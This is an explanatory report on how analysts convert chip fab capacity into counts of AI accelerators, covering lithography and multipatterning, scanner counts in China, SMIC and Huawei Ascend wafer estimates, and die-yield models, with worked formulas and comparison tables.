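# Converting chip fabrication capacity into accelerator-equivalent compute and projecting domestic output

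## How an AI accelerator is made and why its output is estimated

An AI accelerator is a chip package that does the arithmetic of neural networks. It holds one or more processing chips with fast memory beside them, for use in a server. Companies train and run AI models on thousands of these packages at a time, so governments as well as the chip industry want to know how many a country can make. Very few people know this first-hand. For China in particular, outside analysts have to estimate the number from the equipment in the factories by working through the steps of making an accelerator.

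### From blank wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc that a supplier slices from a bar of nearly pure silicon and polishes. A fab is a factory that turns wafers into chips. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 mm across. The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers it begins to process each month. Its nameplate capacity is the number it could start with its tools fully in use, and the number it actually starts may be lower.

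Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer, repeating a cycle that Li describes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a primer for the Dutch toolmaker ASML. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern onto the resist. Developing washes away part of the resist, and etching cuts the pattern into the material underneath. Ion implantation fires charged atoms into parts of the silicon to change how well those parts conduct electricity. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and every layer has to line up with the others to within nanometres.

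Lithography determines how small the transistors can be. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water onto the wafer. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and print much finer patterns. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and each costs more than $150 million, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025). A fab with both uses EUV for the finest layers and DUV for the rest.

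A fab without EUV can still print fine layers by multipatterning, which means building up one layer through several coarser exposures. This takes machine time. On a 7 nm process, a single EUV cycle can do the work of three or four ordinary ones, as Works in Progress' *The World's Most Complex Machine* explains. (The "7 nm" is a label for a generation of manufacturing process. Nothing on the chip need measure 7 nm, and "7 nm-class" covers roughly comparable processes from different companies.)

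After the last layer, technicians test the circuits and a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, each a piece of silicon with one copy of the design. Some dies fail because a speck of dust or a printing fault has ruined a circuit. The yield is the share of dies that work, and the defect density is the average number of flaws that ruin a die per square centimetre of wafer. A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a flaw.

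Accelerator designers want as much silicon as they can get, but a lithography machine cannot print a logic die much larger than about 850 mm², according to a study of China's chip industry by the research group Epoch AI. Newer designs therefore place two or more dies side by side in one package. Counts can be off by a factor of two if they confuse dies with packages. Epoch AI points out that when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, announced how many Blackwell chips the company had shipped, he counted each package as two. Here, "accelerator" always means the finished package, and dies are counted separately.

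The memory comes from other factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes stacks with 8 or 12 layers of DRAM, and manufacturers are now moving to 16. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how SK hynix, a South Korean producer, builds them. The company etches vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with copper, so that each layer can pass power and signals to the next. It thins the wafers, cuts them up, stacks and bonds the dies, and tests each finished stack before it goes further.

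Packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM. They sit next to each other on an interposer, a thin sheet with dense copper wiring that provides thousands of very short connections between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, the baseboard that links the package to the rest of the machine. The best-known version of this technique is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC developed and has run in volume since 2012, according to TSMC's *CoWoS®*. Packaging has its own yield, and failures are expensive because a botched package can scrap the good dies and memory already attached to it. Epoch AI includes this loss in its cost estimates.

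Epoch AI assumes that the fab makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. An accelerator that ships in June therefore contains logic dies made around February, so comparisons of a year's wafer output with the same year's accelerator output have to allow for this lag.

The last step is assembly into servers. Nvidia's accelerators, which it calls GPUs, typically go into servers of eight or racks of 72, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of these systems. The Chinese company Huawei connects 384 of its accelerators across 16 racks in a system called CloudMatrix 384. Estimates of manufacturing output normally count packages before this stage.

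### The companies and the export controls

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, owns no fabs. It designs accelerators, and TSMC, a foundry, makes the dies under contract. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic capacity. The HBM comes from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States.

China has a counterpart for most of these, but not for ASML's EUV business. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, makes 7 nm-class chips without EUV. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is at an early stage of producing HBM.

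Four Ascend models matter for the estimates. The 910B, the main product of 2024, has one logic die. The 910C, the flagship of 2025, has two. The 950PR and 950DT, both from 2026, share a compute die but differ in their memory. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR has 128 GB of memory, probably of a cheaper kind than HBM, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. It is used mainly for processing the prompt, the first stage of answering a query. The 950DT has up to 144 GB and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, which suits it to training and generating text. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC makes the 950PR on its N+3 process.

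US export controls explain much of this arrangement. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept full processing power but had slower connections. A second rule closed that loophole in October 2023. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes this sequence in detail. US and allied controls on manufacturing tools keep EUV machines out of China, though Chinese fabs can still buy or use immersion DUV. Other rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign fabs such as TSMC's, and in December 2024 the United States extended the controls to HBM.

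Huawei nevertheless obtained a great deal of foreign material, some by stockpiling before the rules took effect and some in breach of them. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. "Domestic output", meaning accelerators made in a country, is therefore ambiguous, and a figure for it is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the figure includes accelerators with foreign dies or memory.

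### Who wants the numbers, and why they have to be modelled

Officials who write export controls want to know whether the controls work. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that the concern was mistaken because Huawei makes too few chips and its chips are too weak. The dispute depends largely on how many chips Huawei makes, a figure that neither side can look up. The licensing rules that followed also depend on chip volumes. Epoch AI notes that one rule, from January 2026, caps H200 exports to China at half of the chip's cumulative US sales. Exporters also have to show that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.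 Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists assessing this condition as one use for its data.

AI forecasters want to know the total stock of chips and how fast it is growing, because these limit how much research a country's laboratories can do and how many models they can train and run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives this reason for counting chips. Investors want to know what the chip companies will earn. Banks and brokers including Bernstein, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan produce their own shipment estimates but generally don't publish the models behind them.

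The companies disclose little. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and SMIC does not say how many of its wafers carry Ascend dies. Huawei often discusses its chips but rarely gives quantities. At a press session in September 2026, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said of the 950PR only that the total supply on the market was not very large; the transcript is in 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Xu also thought that Ascend's share of the Chinese market should be larger than Nvidia's, but Huawei supplied no data to support this, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. According to Huawei's announcement that week, *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs. But a SuperPoD is a large system of linked accelerators, and the number of systems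 in use is a poor guide to how many chips were made in a given year or where their parts came from.

Not every Chinese chip designer keeps its output secret. Cambricon, a smaller, publicly listed designer, states in its annual report how many units it made and sold. Analysts still have to estimate how many of these were data-centre accelerators, because the total also includes cheap chips for small devices.

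### Bottom-up and top-down estimates

The bottom-up method follows the order of manufacture. Installed tools give wafers and wafers give working dies. Dies, memory and packaging capacity together give accelerators. An accelerator needs all three, so the scarcest sets the total:

$$\text{accelerators} = \min(\text{logic},\ \text{memory},\ \text{packaging})$$

$$\text{compute} = \text{accelerators} \times \text{performance per accelerator}$$

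Each term inside the brackets is the number of accelerators that input would allow if the other two were plentiful. Suppose a manufacturer has 200 good logic dies and needs two per accelerator, has 480 good HBM stacks and needs eight per accelerator, and can package 90 accelerators. Logic allows 100 accelerators, packaging 90 and memory 60. If nothing fails in packaging, the manufacturer makes 60, and doubling its supply of logic wafers would only add to its spare dies. The input that runs out first is the binding constraint, and in practice it has often been memory. Performance in the second line is usually given in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak arithmetic rate as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100.

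The first line is more complicated for a company with several products, because a shortage may affect only some of them. The 950PR seems not to use HBM, and if so, an HBM shortage limits output of the 950DT but not the 950PR. The analyst has to divide the shared compute dies between the two models and find the minimum for each.

The top-down method starts from revenue or reported shipments. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly computing revenue, splits it among chip models using management's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. The price estimate is the method's main weakness. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025 between $22,000 and $30,000, and the same revenue gives 36% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one. Some of the revenue also comes from complete servers, which contain much besides accelerators.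 The method still did fairly well when Epoch AI compared it with Huang's disclosure. Its count of Blackwell packages was about 15% too low, and its count for the previous generation was slightly too high.

This method is much harder to apply to Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, but outsiders have no reliable price list to divide that figure by. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and says that no authoritative figure exists.

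The two methods also suit different questions. Sales figures cover what a company has sold, wherever the parts came from. They cannot be used to work out what would happen if the foreign memory ran out, or how many accelerators a new fab will add in two years. An analyst needs the bottom-up method to answer those questions, and must accept an assumption at every step. The steps can also be run in reverse. Epoch AI starts with the accelerators that American designers sold and calculates the wafers, memory and packaging that must have gone into them.

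The two methods can check each other reasonably well for Nvidia, because its revenue is public. For Huawei, the check is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI has no sales figures from the company, so its dataset of chip sales combines outside analysts' volume estimates, and for the 910C in 2025 it gives most weight to those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. But according to McGuire, SemiAnalysis has itself reasoned from the supply of dies and the shortage of HBM. A shipment figure derived this way already comes from a bottom-up model, so if a second bottom-up model produces a similar figure, that may be because the two share assumptions.

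## From installed tools to wafers per month

The bottom-up method starts with the machines in a fab. For any one type of machine, the number of wafers that the fab can process in a month is

$$W = \frac{N \times r \times h}{e}$$

Here *N* is the number of machines, *r* is each machine's throughput in wafers per hour, and *h* is the number of hours a machine spends on wafers for sale, out of about 730 in a month. The last term, *e*, is the number of times each wafer has to pass through this type of machine. In lithography, that is the number of exposures per wafer, where one exposure prints one pattern across the whole wafer. A scanner (the usual name for a modern lithography machine) that handles 100 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month makes 60,000 exposures. If every wafer needs 30 exposures, the scanner supports 2,000 wafers a month.

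Throughput and productive hours are both less certain than they look. If a fab gives the photoresist a larger dose of light than the toolmaker assumed, each wafer takes longer to expose. Maintenance, breakdowns and test wafers reduce the productive hours. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists an uptime above 97% for this immersion scanner, which China has bought in large numbers, but a scanner that is available to run may still be waiting for wafers.

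The same formula works for etching, deposition and inspection machines, each with its own numbers. Every wafer has to go through all of them, so the type with the least capacity limits the fab's output. Outsiders can't calculate this for a whole fab, because a fab running 100,000 wafers a month has more than 5,000 pieces of equipment, according to SEMI, the industry's trade association. Analysts usually count only the scanners, which are few, expensive and nearly all from one company. This gives an upper limit on the fab's output. SEMI also says a wafer takes an average of four months to get through a fab of that size, so a new line finishes its first wafers months after starting them.

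### A check on EUV machines

Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, ran the formula in reverse. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, and in this March 2026 interview estimated how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, using Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of accelerators. Those chips need about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer has around 70 layers of lithography, 20 of which use EUV, so the 3 nm wafers account for

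$$55{,}000 \times 20 = 1.1 \text{ million exposures}$$

Patel estimates a total of roughly two million exposures once the 5 nm and memory wafers are included, but doesn't give exposures per wafer for either. The 900,000 exposures left for these wafers seem plausible. Even at 20 exposures each, the 5 nm wafers would add only 120,000, leaving 780,000 for memory, or 4.6 per DRAM wafer. If the 5 nm wafers needed almost none, memory would get 5.3 per DRAM wafer. Either figure is consistent with memory makers using EUV for only a few layers.

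On the supply side, Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. With 8,760 hours in a year:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760} = \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{591{,}300} \approx 3.4$$

Patel says three and a half, so the figures agree to within rounding. The machines can be reused, so three and a half of them can supply a gigawatt of chips every year. At Patel's prices, that much lithography equipment costs $1.2 billion, and the data centre it supplies costs $50 billion.

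The interview projects about 700 EUV machines in the world by 2030, which at 3.5 per gigawatt would allow 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. That assumes every machine makes AI chips, but Patel says some will be needed for phones and PCs. The estimate also ignores improvements in throughput, which have been rapid and would raise the total. Patel expects other shortages to hold back production until 2028 or 2029, when EUV machines become the main limit.

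### What multipatterning costs

Chinese fabs need multipatterning at 7 nm because optics limits how fine a line one exposure can print:

$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

*CD*, the critical dimension, is the width of the finest line. The wavelength *λ* is 193 nm, and the numerical aperture *NA*, a measure of how much light the lens collects, is 1.35 for immersion. The factor *k*₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The narrowest possible line is therefore 36 nm wide, and with an equal gap beside each line, the lines can repeat about every 71 nm. The finest metal lines on TSMC's 7 nm process repeat every 40 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, so a single immersion exposure cannot print them.

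The simplest remedy, which the industry site SemiWiki describes, is to print and etch half the lines, then print and etch the other half in the gaps. This halves the spacing but doubles the scanner's work on that layer. Chipmakers can also use self-aligned patterning, in which they print coarse lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film and use the film as the pattern for the next step. Doing this twice turns one printed line into four. Self-aligned patterning saves exposures, though the fab still needs extra ones to cut the lines to length. It also adds much more work for the deposition and etching machines, so in a fab that relies on it heavily, etching capacity may limit output before scanner capacity does.

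Published counts of the extra exposures are hard to compare. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* reported ASML's count of 34 lithography steps with immersion against nine with EUV alone, made before 7 nm chips were in volume production. ASML was trying to get chipmakers to adopt EUV at the time, so it had a reason to stress the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison based on SMIC's process, with roughly 19 multipatterning masks against about ten for a version that uses EUV, but it covers only the layers up to the second layer of metal wiring. A capacity estimate needs a count for the whole wafer. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) counted just over 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical.

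Their estimate for SMIC's first 7 nm fab is the clearest published example of the conversion. ASML claimed 330 exposures an hour for its latest model in the NXT:1980 series. Patel and colleagues halved this to 165, on the assumption that SMIC uses twice the dose and has somewhat older versions. They had heard that the fab would get 15 immersion scanners, and to be cautious they assigned all 60 layers to them:

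$$\frac{15 \times 165 \times 730}{60} \approx 30{,}000 \text{ wafers per month}$$

The published number leaves no time for maintenance. With the machines running 90% of the time, the fab would make about 27,000 wafers a month. Chinese rumours at the time put the fab at 50,000, which Patel and colleagues thought possible if SMIC cut the number of layers to 50 and used a lower dose. That output implies about 228 exposures an hour with no downtime.

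The range that these assumptions allow is wide. At 90% uptime, one immersion scanner supports the following number of 7 nm-class wafers a month:

| Exposures per wafer | At 165 exposures an hour | At 330 exposures an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,710 | 5,420 |
| 50 | 2,170 | 4,340 |
| 60 | 1,810 | 3,610 |

The table's cautious estimate, about 1,800 wafers per machine, is the safer one to use for China. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that Chinese fabs seem to make advanced chips on these machines with much lower efficiency and yield.

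If EUV replaced the 34 immersion steps in ASML's count, and the other 26 of the 60 layers stayed on immersion machines, each immersion machine could serve 2.3 times as many wafers. This calculation mixes two different counts, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

### Counting the machines in China

No public register lists scanners by fab. Customs statistics record the number, value and origin of imported machines but not which production line they go to. Announcements of new fabs give planned capacity, often years ahead. Toolmakers publish China's share of their revenue, but this understates its share of the machines sold. In 2024 China bought 59% of the lithography systems that ASML sold but accounted for only 36% of the revenue, according to the House committee, because it could not buy the expensive EUV models.

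It can also be unclear what a reported tool count covers. In 2023 ASML's China president said the company had 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in the country, but metrology machines only measure wafers and don't print patterns on them. The same interview, in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), mentioned ASML's worldwide production target of 500 to 600 DUV machines a year. A mistranslation turned this target into a forecast of 600 machines installed in China. Tom's Hardware has corrected the error in the text of *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, but not in the headline.

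AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives a better figure of about 180 DUV machines imported by China between 2021 and 2024. "DUV" also covers older dry machines, which print without water, but the House committee's data suggest that the 180 are immersion scanners. China took 26% of ASML's immersion machines in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. At ASML's current rate of about 130 immersion machines a year, those shares add up to 183 machines.

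If all 180 scanners worked on 7 nm-class wafers at the cautious rate, China could process about 325,000 a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's actual capacity at the end of 2025 at 45,000 a month, which needs only 25 scanners at that rate. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis had argued that SMIC alone could reach well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by reassigning its more than one hundred DUV tools. For the next couple of years, then, we can infer little about 7 nm output from the number of scanners in the country. Output depends more on what the fabs use them for and whether they can equip complete lines around them.

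### Why machines don't become 7 nm wafers

Most of the scanners are used for other products, such as 28 nm chips and memory, which also require immersion machines. CXMT makes its newer DRAM with immersion multipatterning. Tom's Hardware expects CXMT to reach about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020, and that growth takes up a lot of scanner time.

An outsider also cannot tell from a machine's sales record which process it is used for. US rules required a licence to send NXT:1980i scanners to certain advanced fabs but not to the rest of China. Chinese orders for the model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, ostensibly for fabs making older chips, but the House committee points out that the same machine can print 7 nm. In 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie accused SMIC of buying equipment for "28 nm" and using it for 7 nm. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack a Mole* describes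 an automated overhead track that carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs, so a scanner in one building can work on wafers that belong to the other.

Some machines aren't running at all. Chinese companies ordered equipment early because they expected new controls, but they couldn't always get a complete set. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance without the supporting equipment, so the machines might not form production lines that year. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes the remarks. Zhao didn't specify which machines, but this is still about the most useful disclosure SMIC has made for modellers, because it shows that the scarcest-tool rule applies at the most important company.

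One candidate for the missing equipment is the coater track, which applies photoresist and develops it after exposure. Fabs buy it together with the scanner, and Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of the market in 2022. China makes more of its own equipment in other categories. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that domestic suppliers provided more than 40% of China's etching and thin-film deposition purchases in 2025, but only 25% in metrology and 18% in lithography, where most of their machines were for older chips or packaging.

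Servicing affects *h* and *r* directly, because scanners need regular spare parts. Former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink has said the company can service most of its machines in China but cannot use export-controlled parts of US origin. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines anywhere in China, but it had not had a floor vote by late July. If it passed, a projection that held uptime at 90% would soon be too high, though nobody has published a good estimate of how fast the fleet would deteriorate. Chinese fabs have been preparing by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts. They have also got more out of their existing scanners with upgrades from unofficial suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*, so the effective fleet can grow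 without new imports.

### Scanners made in China

According to Patel, all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity ran on ASML's DUV machines until 2026. In July 2026 Reuters named Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023, as the maker of the first domestic immersion scanners to go into production. Its unnamed source, quoted in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By the end of July it had delivered the first five and fabs had begun validating them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

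Aishengna has not published its machine's throughput or its overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up one pattern with the one below. Overlay is critical when a single layer takes several exposures. Tom's Hardware's survey of the industry reports that the machine prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multipatterning. An earlier prototype from Yuliangsheng, whose engineers Aishengna took on, was compared in the *Financial Times* with the NXT:1950i, an ASML model from around 2008.

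The formula's result depends heavily on the missing numbers. If all 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 performed like the ASML scanners in the cautious case above, they would support about 45,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, as many as SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025. At half the throughput and 60% uptime, the figure drops to 15,000. Both cases are generous for 2027, since the first machines are for validation and the 2027 target depends on component suppliers who have already caused delays. Some critical parts still come from Japan. Each machine also needs immersion photoresist, and Chinese companies hold less than 1% of that market.

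UBS analysts expect China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts that Chinese fabs will use domestic machines for 7 nm production on a large commercial scale between 2032 and 2038, with a midpoint near 2035. Much of the difference comes from the milestones they chose, since a company could sell plenty of scanners for 28 nm production before fabs use domestic machines for 7 nm at that scale.

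One of the group's methods compares the 2025 Chinese prototype with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight more years to ship the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would have a comparable scanner in 2033 and commercial 7 nm production in 2036. The group acknowledges that this forecast rests on a single precedent. Chinese engineers can copy what worked for ASML and skip its dead ends, but their suppliers have far less experience than ASML's had. The forecast came out a month before the news about Aishengna, but it already took into account reports of a 2027 target for mass production. Patel is more optimistic and expects fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, but calls that number a shot in the dark. Even if the optimistic forecasts are right, Chinese scanners will add few 7 nm wafers before 2028.

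### Published capacity figures

Most projections of Chinese AI chip output borrow their wafer figure, most often from SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative. The figures cover all of SMIC's customers, including those who want phone chips, so an estimate of accelerator output has to count only part of that capacity.

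The Japanese newspaper Nikkei gave a much lower starting point in February 2026. According to Reuters' summary, *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of its most advanced chips, aimed for 100,000 within one to two years, and wanted to add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware reports these as monthly figures. Its headline gives the 2030 target as half a million, but if the 500,000 come on top of the 100,000, the target is 600,000.

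Tom's Hardware also cites a UBS estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for processes at 28 nm and finer. That category is broader than SemiAnalysis's, so 7 nm output must be smaller than the UBS total.

| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers per month | Immersion scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, end of 2025 | SMIC's capacity, 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 25 |
| The same, 2026 | as above | 60,000 | 33 |
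| The same, 2027 | as above | 80,000 | 44 |
| Nikkei, via Reuters, early 2026 | China's output, 7 nm and 5 nm level | under 20,000 | up to 11 |
| The same, target for 2027–28 | as above | 100,000 | 55 |
| The same, target for 2030 | as above | 600,000 | 332 |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware, early 2026 | China's capacity, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 | (mixed processes) |

The last column uses the cautious rate of about 1,800 wafers per scanner. A 5 nm-class process without EUV needs more exposures, so targets that include this process would take more scanners than the table shows.

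The SemiAnalysis and Nikkei figures differ by more than a factor of two for almost the same date. Part of the reason may be that Nikkei describes output while SemiAnalysis describes capacity, some of which can be idle. But SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity across all processes in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. It seems more likely that the sources disagree about how much 7 nm capacity SMIC has. For early 2026, anything from just under 20,000 to 50,000 wafers per month is defensible, and a projection that uses only the SemiAnalysis figure starts near the top of that range.

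SemiAnalysis's growth path needs 19 more scanners over two years, which is plausible given that China bought about 90 in 2024 alone. It would still be a large part of SMIC's expansion. Zhao expected the company to add about 40,000 wafers a month across all its processes in 2026, and SemiAnalysis's forecast would put 15,000 of those at 7 nm and below. But the 2030 target would require devoting nearly twice as many scanners to advanced logic as China imported for all uses from 2021 to 2024, and with Chinese machines so far behind, there is no visible source for them.

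When capacity is growing, multiplying the exit rate (the monthly rate at the end of the year) by twelve overstates the year's output. If SMIC went steadily from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 at the end of 2026, it would start about 630,000 wafers during 2026. Twelve times the exit rate is 720,000, which is 14% too many.

China's figure may soon exceed SMIC's. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported in March 2026 that Huali, the contract manufacturing arm of the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7 nm process in Shanghai with help from SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close links to Huawei. Huawei-linked companies, including PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines, some intended for processes finer than 10 nm. In 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that the combined output of Huawei's own fabs could exceed SMIC's by 2026. There is no sign of this at 7 nm. In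 August 2026 SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic. A month earlier, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) had described 15 chip companies competing for that capacity. No public estimate gives a wafer count for the new fabs at 7 nm, and a projection that includes them before they start volume production is counting capacity that is only planned.

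## From wafers to working logic dies

An estimate of a fab's AI die output multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{good dies per month} = W \times s \times N \times Y$$

*W* is the number of advanced wafers the fab processes per month, and *s* is the share that carries AI dies. *N* is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, and *Y* is the yield. Geometry determines *N* to within a few per cent. For China, *s* and *Y* are both disputed, and an estimate of either could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

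### Dies per wafer

Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so every wafer loses some silicon at its edge. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use a common approximation:

$$N = \frac{\pi (d/2)^2}{A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and *A* is the die's area. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives an upper limit on the number of dies, and the subtraction removes the partial dies at the edge. According to Epoch AI, each logic die in Huawei's 910C is about 665 mm². The wafer has room for 106 of these by area and loses 26 at the edge, which leaves 80. The Ascend 950's dies are about 400 mm² each, and 143 of them fit.

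The formula ignores the narrow gaps left for the saw, so real layouts can differ by a few dies. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that Morgan Stanley counts 78 dies per wafer for the 910B, and that the 910C uses two of these dies. That count would fit a die of about 680 mm². The same article says a wafer holds 39 "910C dies", which means 39 pairs. Treating 39 as a count of single dies and dividing by two again would wrongly halve the estimate.

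### Why large dies fail more often

The simplest yield model assumes that flaws land on the wafer at random and that a single flaw ruins a die. If the defect density is *D* flaws per square centimetre and the die has an area of *A* square centimetres, the average die has *DA* flaws. The Poisson distribution then gives the share of dies with none:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Epoch AI uses Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip as a starting point. Its die measures 137 mm², and Epoch AI assumes that 70% of these dies work. The defect density follows from that:

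$$D = \frac{-\ln 0.70}{1.37} \approx 0.26 \text{ per cm}^2$$

At the same density, a 400 mm² die yields 35%, a 665 mm² die 18% and an 800 mm² die 12%. The results for large dies depend heavily on the assumed 70% yield for the phone chip. If the phone chip yielded 60%, the 665 mm² die would yield 8%, and if it yielded 80%, the 665 mm² die would yield 34%.

Real flaws often come in clusters, because a scratch or a faulty tool damages one patch of a wafer and leaves the rest clean. For a given average density of flaws, clustering raises the yield because several flaws can land on a die that one flaw would have ruined anyway. The effect is greatest for large dies, since each is big enough to contain a whole cluster.

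Murphy's model allows for this by letting the defect density vary around its average:

$$Y = \left(\frac{1 - e^{-DA}}{DA}\right)^2$$

The negative binomial model, which Du and colleagues use, has an adjustable clustering parameter, *α*:

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{DA}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

A small *α* means strong clustering, and as *α* grows the result approaches the Poisson yield. Du and colleagues use values between 1 and 8 for three older processes, from 65 nm to 28 nm. SMIC doesn't disclose a value for its 7 nm-class processes, so the value of 2 in the table below is only illustrative. All three models start from a phone chip that yields 70%.

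| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, *α* = 2 | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 38% | 41% | 50–58 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 22% | 26% | 14–21 |
| Near the size limit | 800 | 64 | 12% | 17% | 22% | 8–14 |

The Poisson model is pessimistic when an analyst scales up from a small die. For the 910C's die, changing the model raises the estimated number of good dies by half, even with the same phone chip data.

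### Huawei's smaller dies

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched from two 665 mm² dies in the 910C to two 400 mm² dies in the 950 because of yield. On the Poisson figures, a wafer gives about 50 good dies of the smaller size, enough for 25 accelerators, or 14 of the larger size, enough for seven. Part of that gain only reflects the smaller amount of silicon in each 950, but the working silicon per wafer also roughly doubles, from about 9,400 mm² to 20,000 mm².

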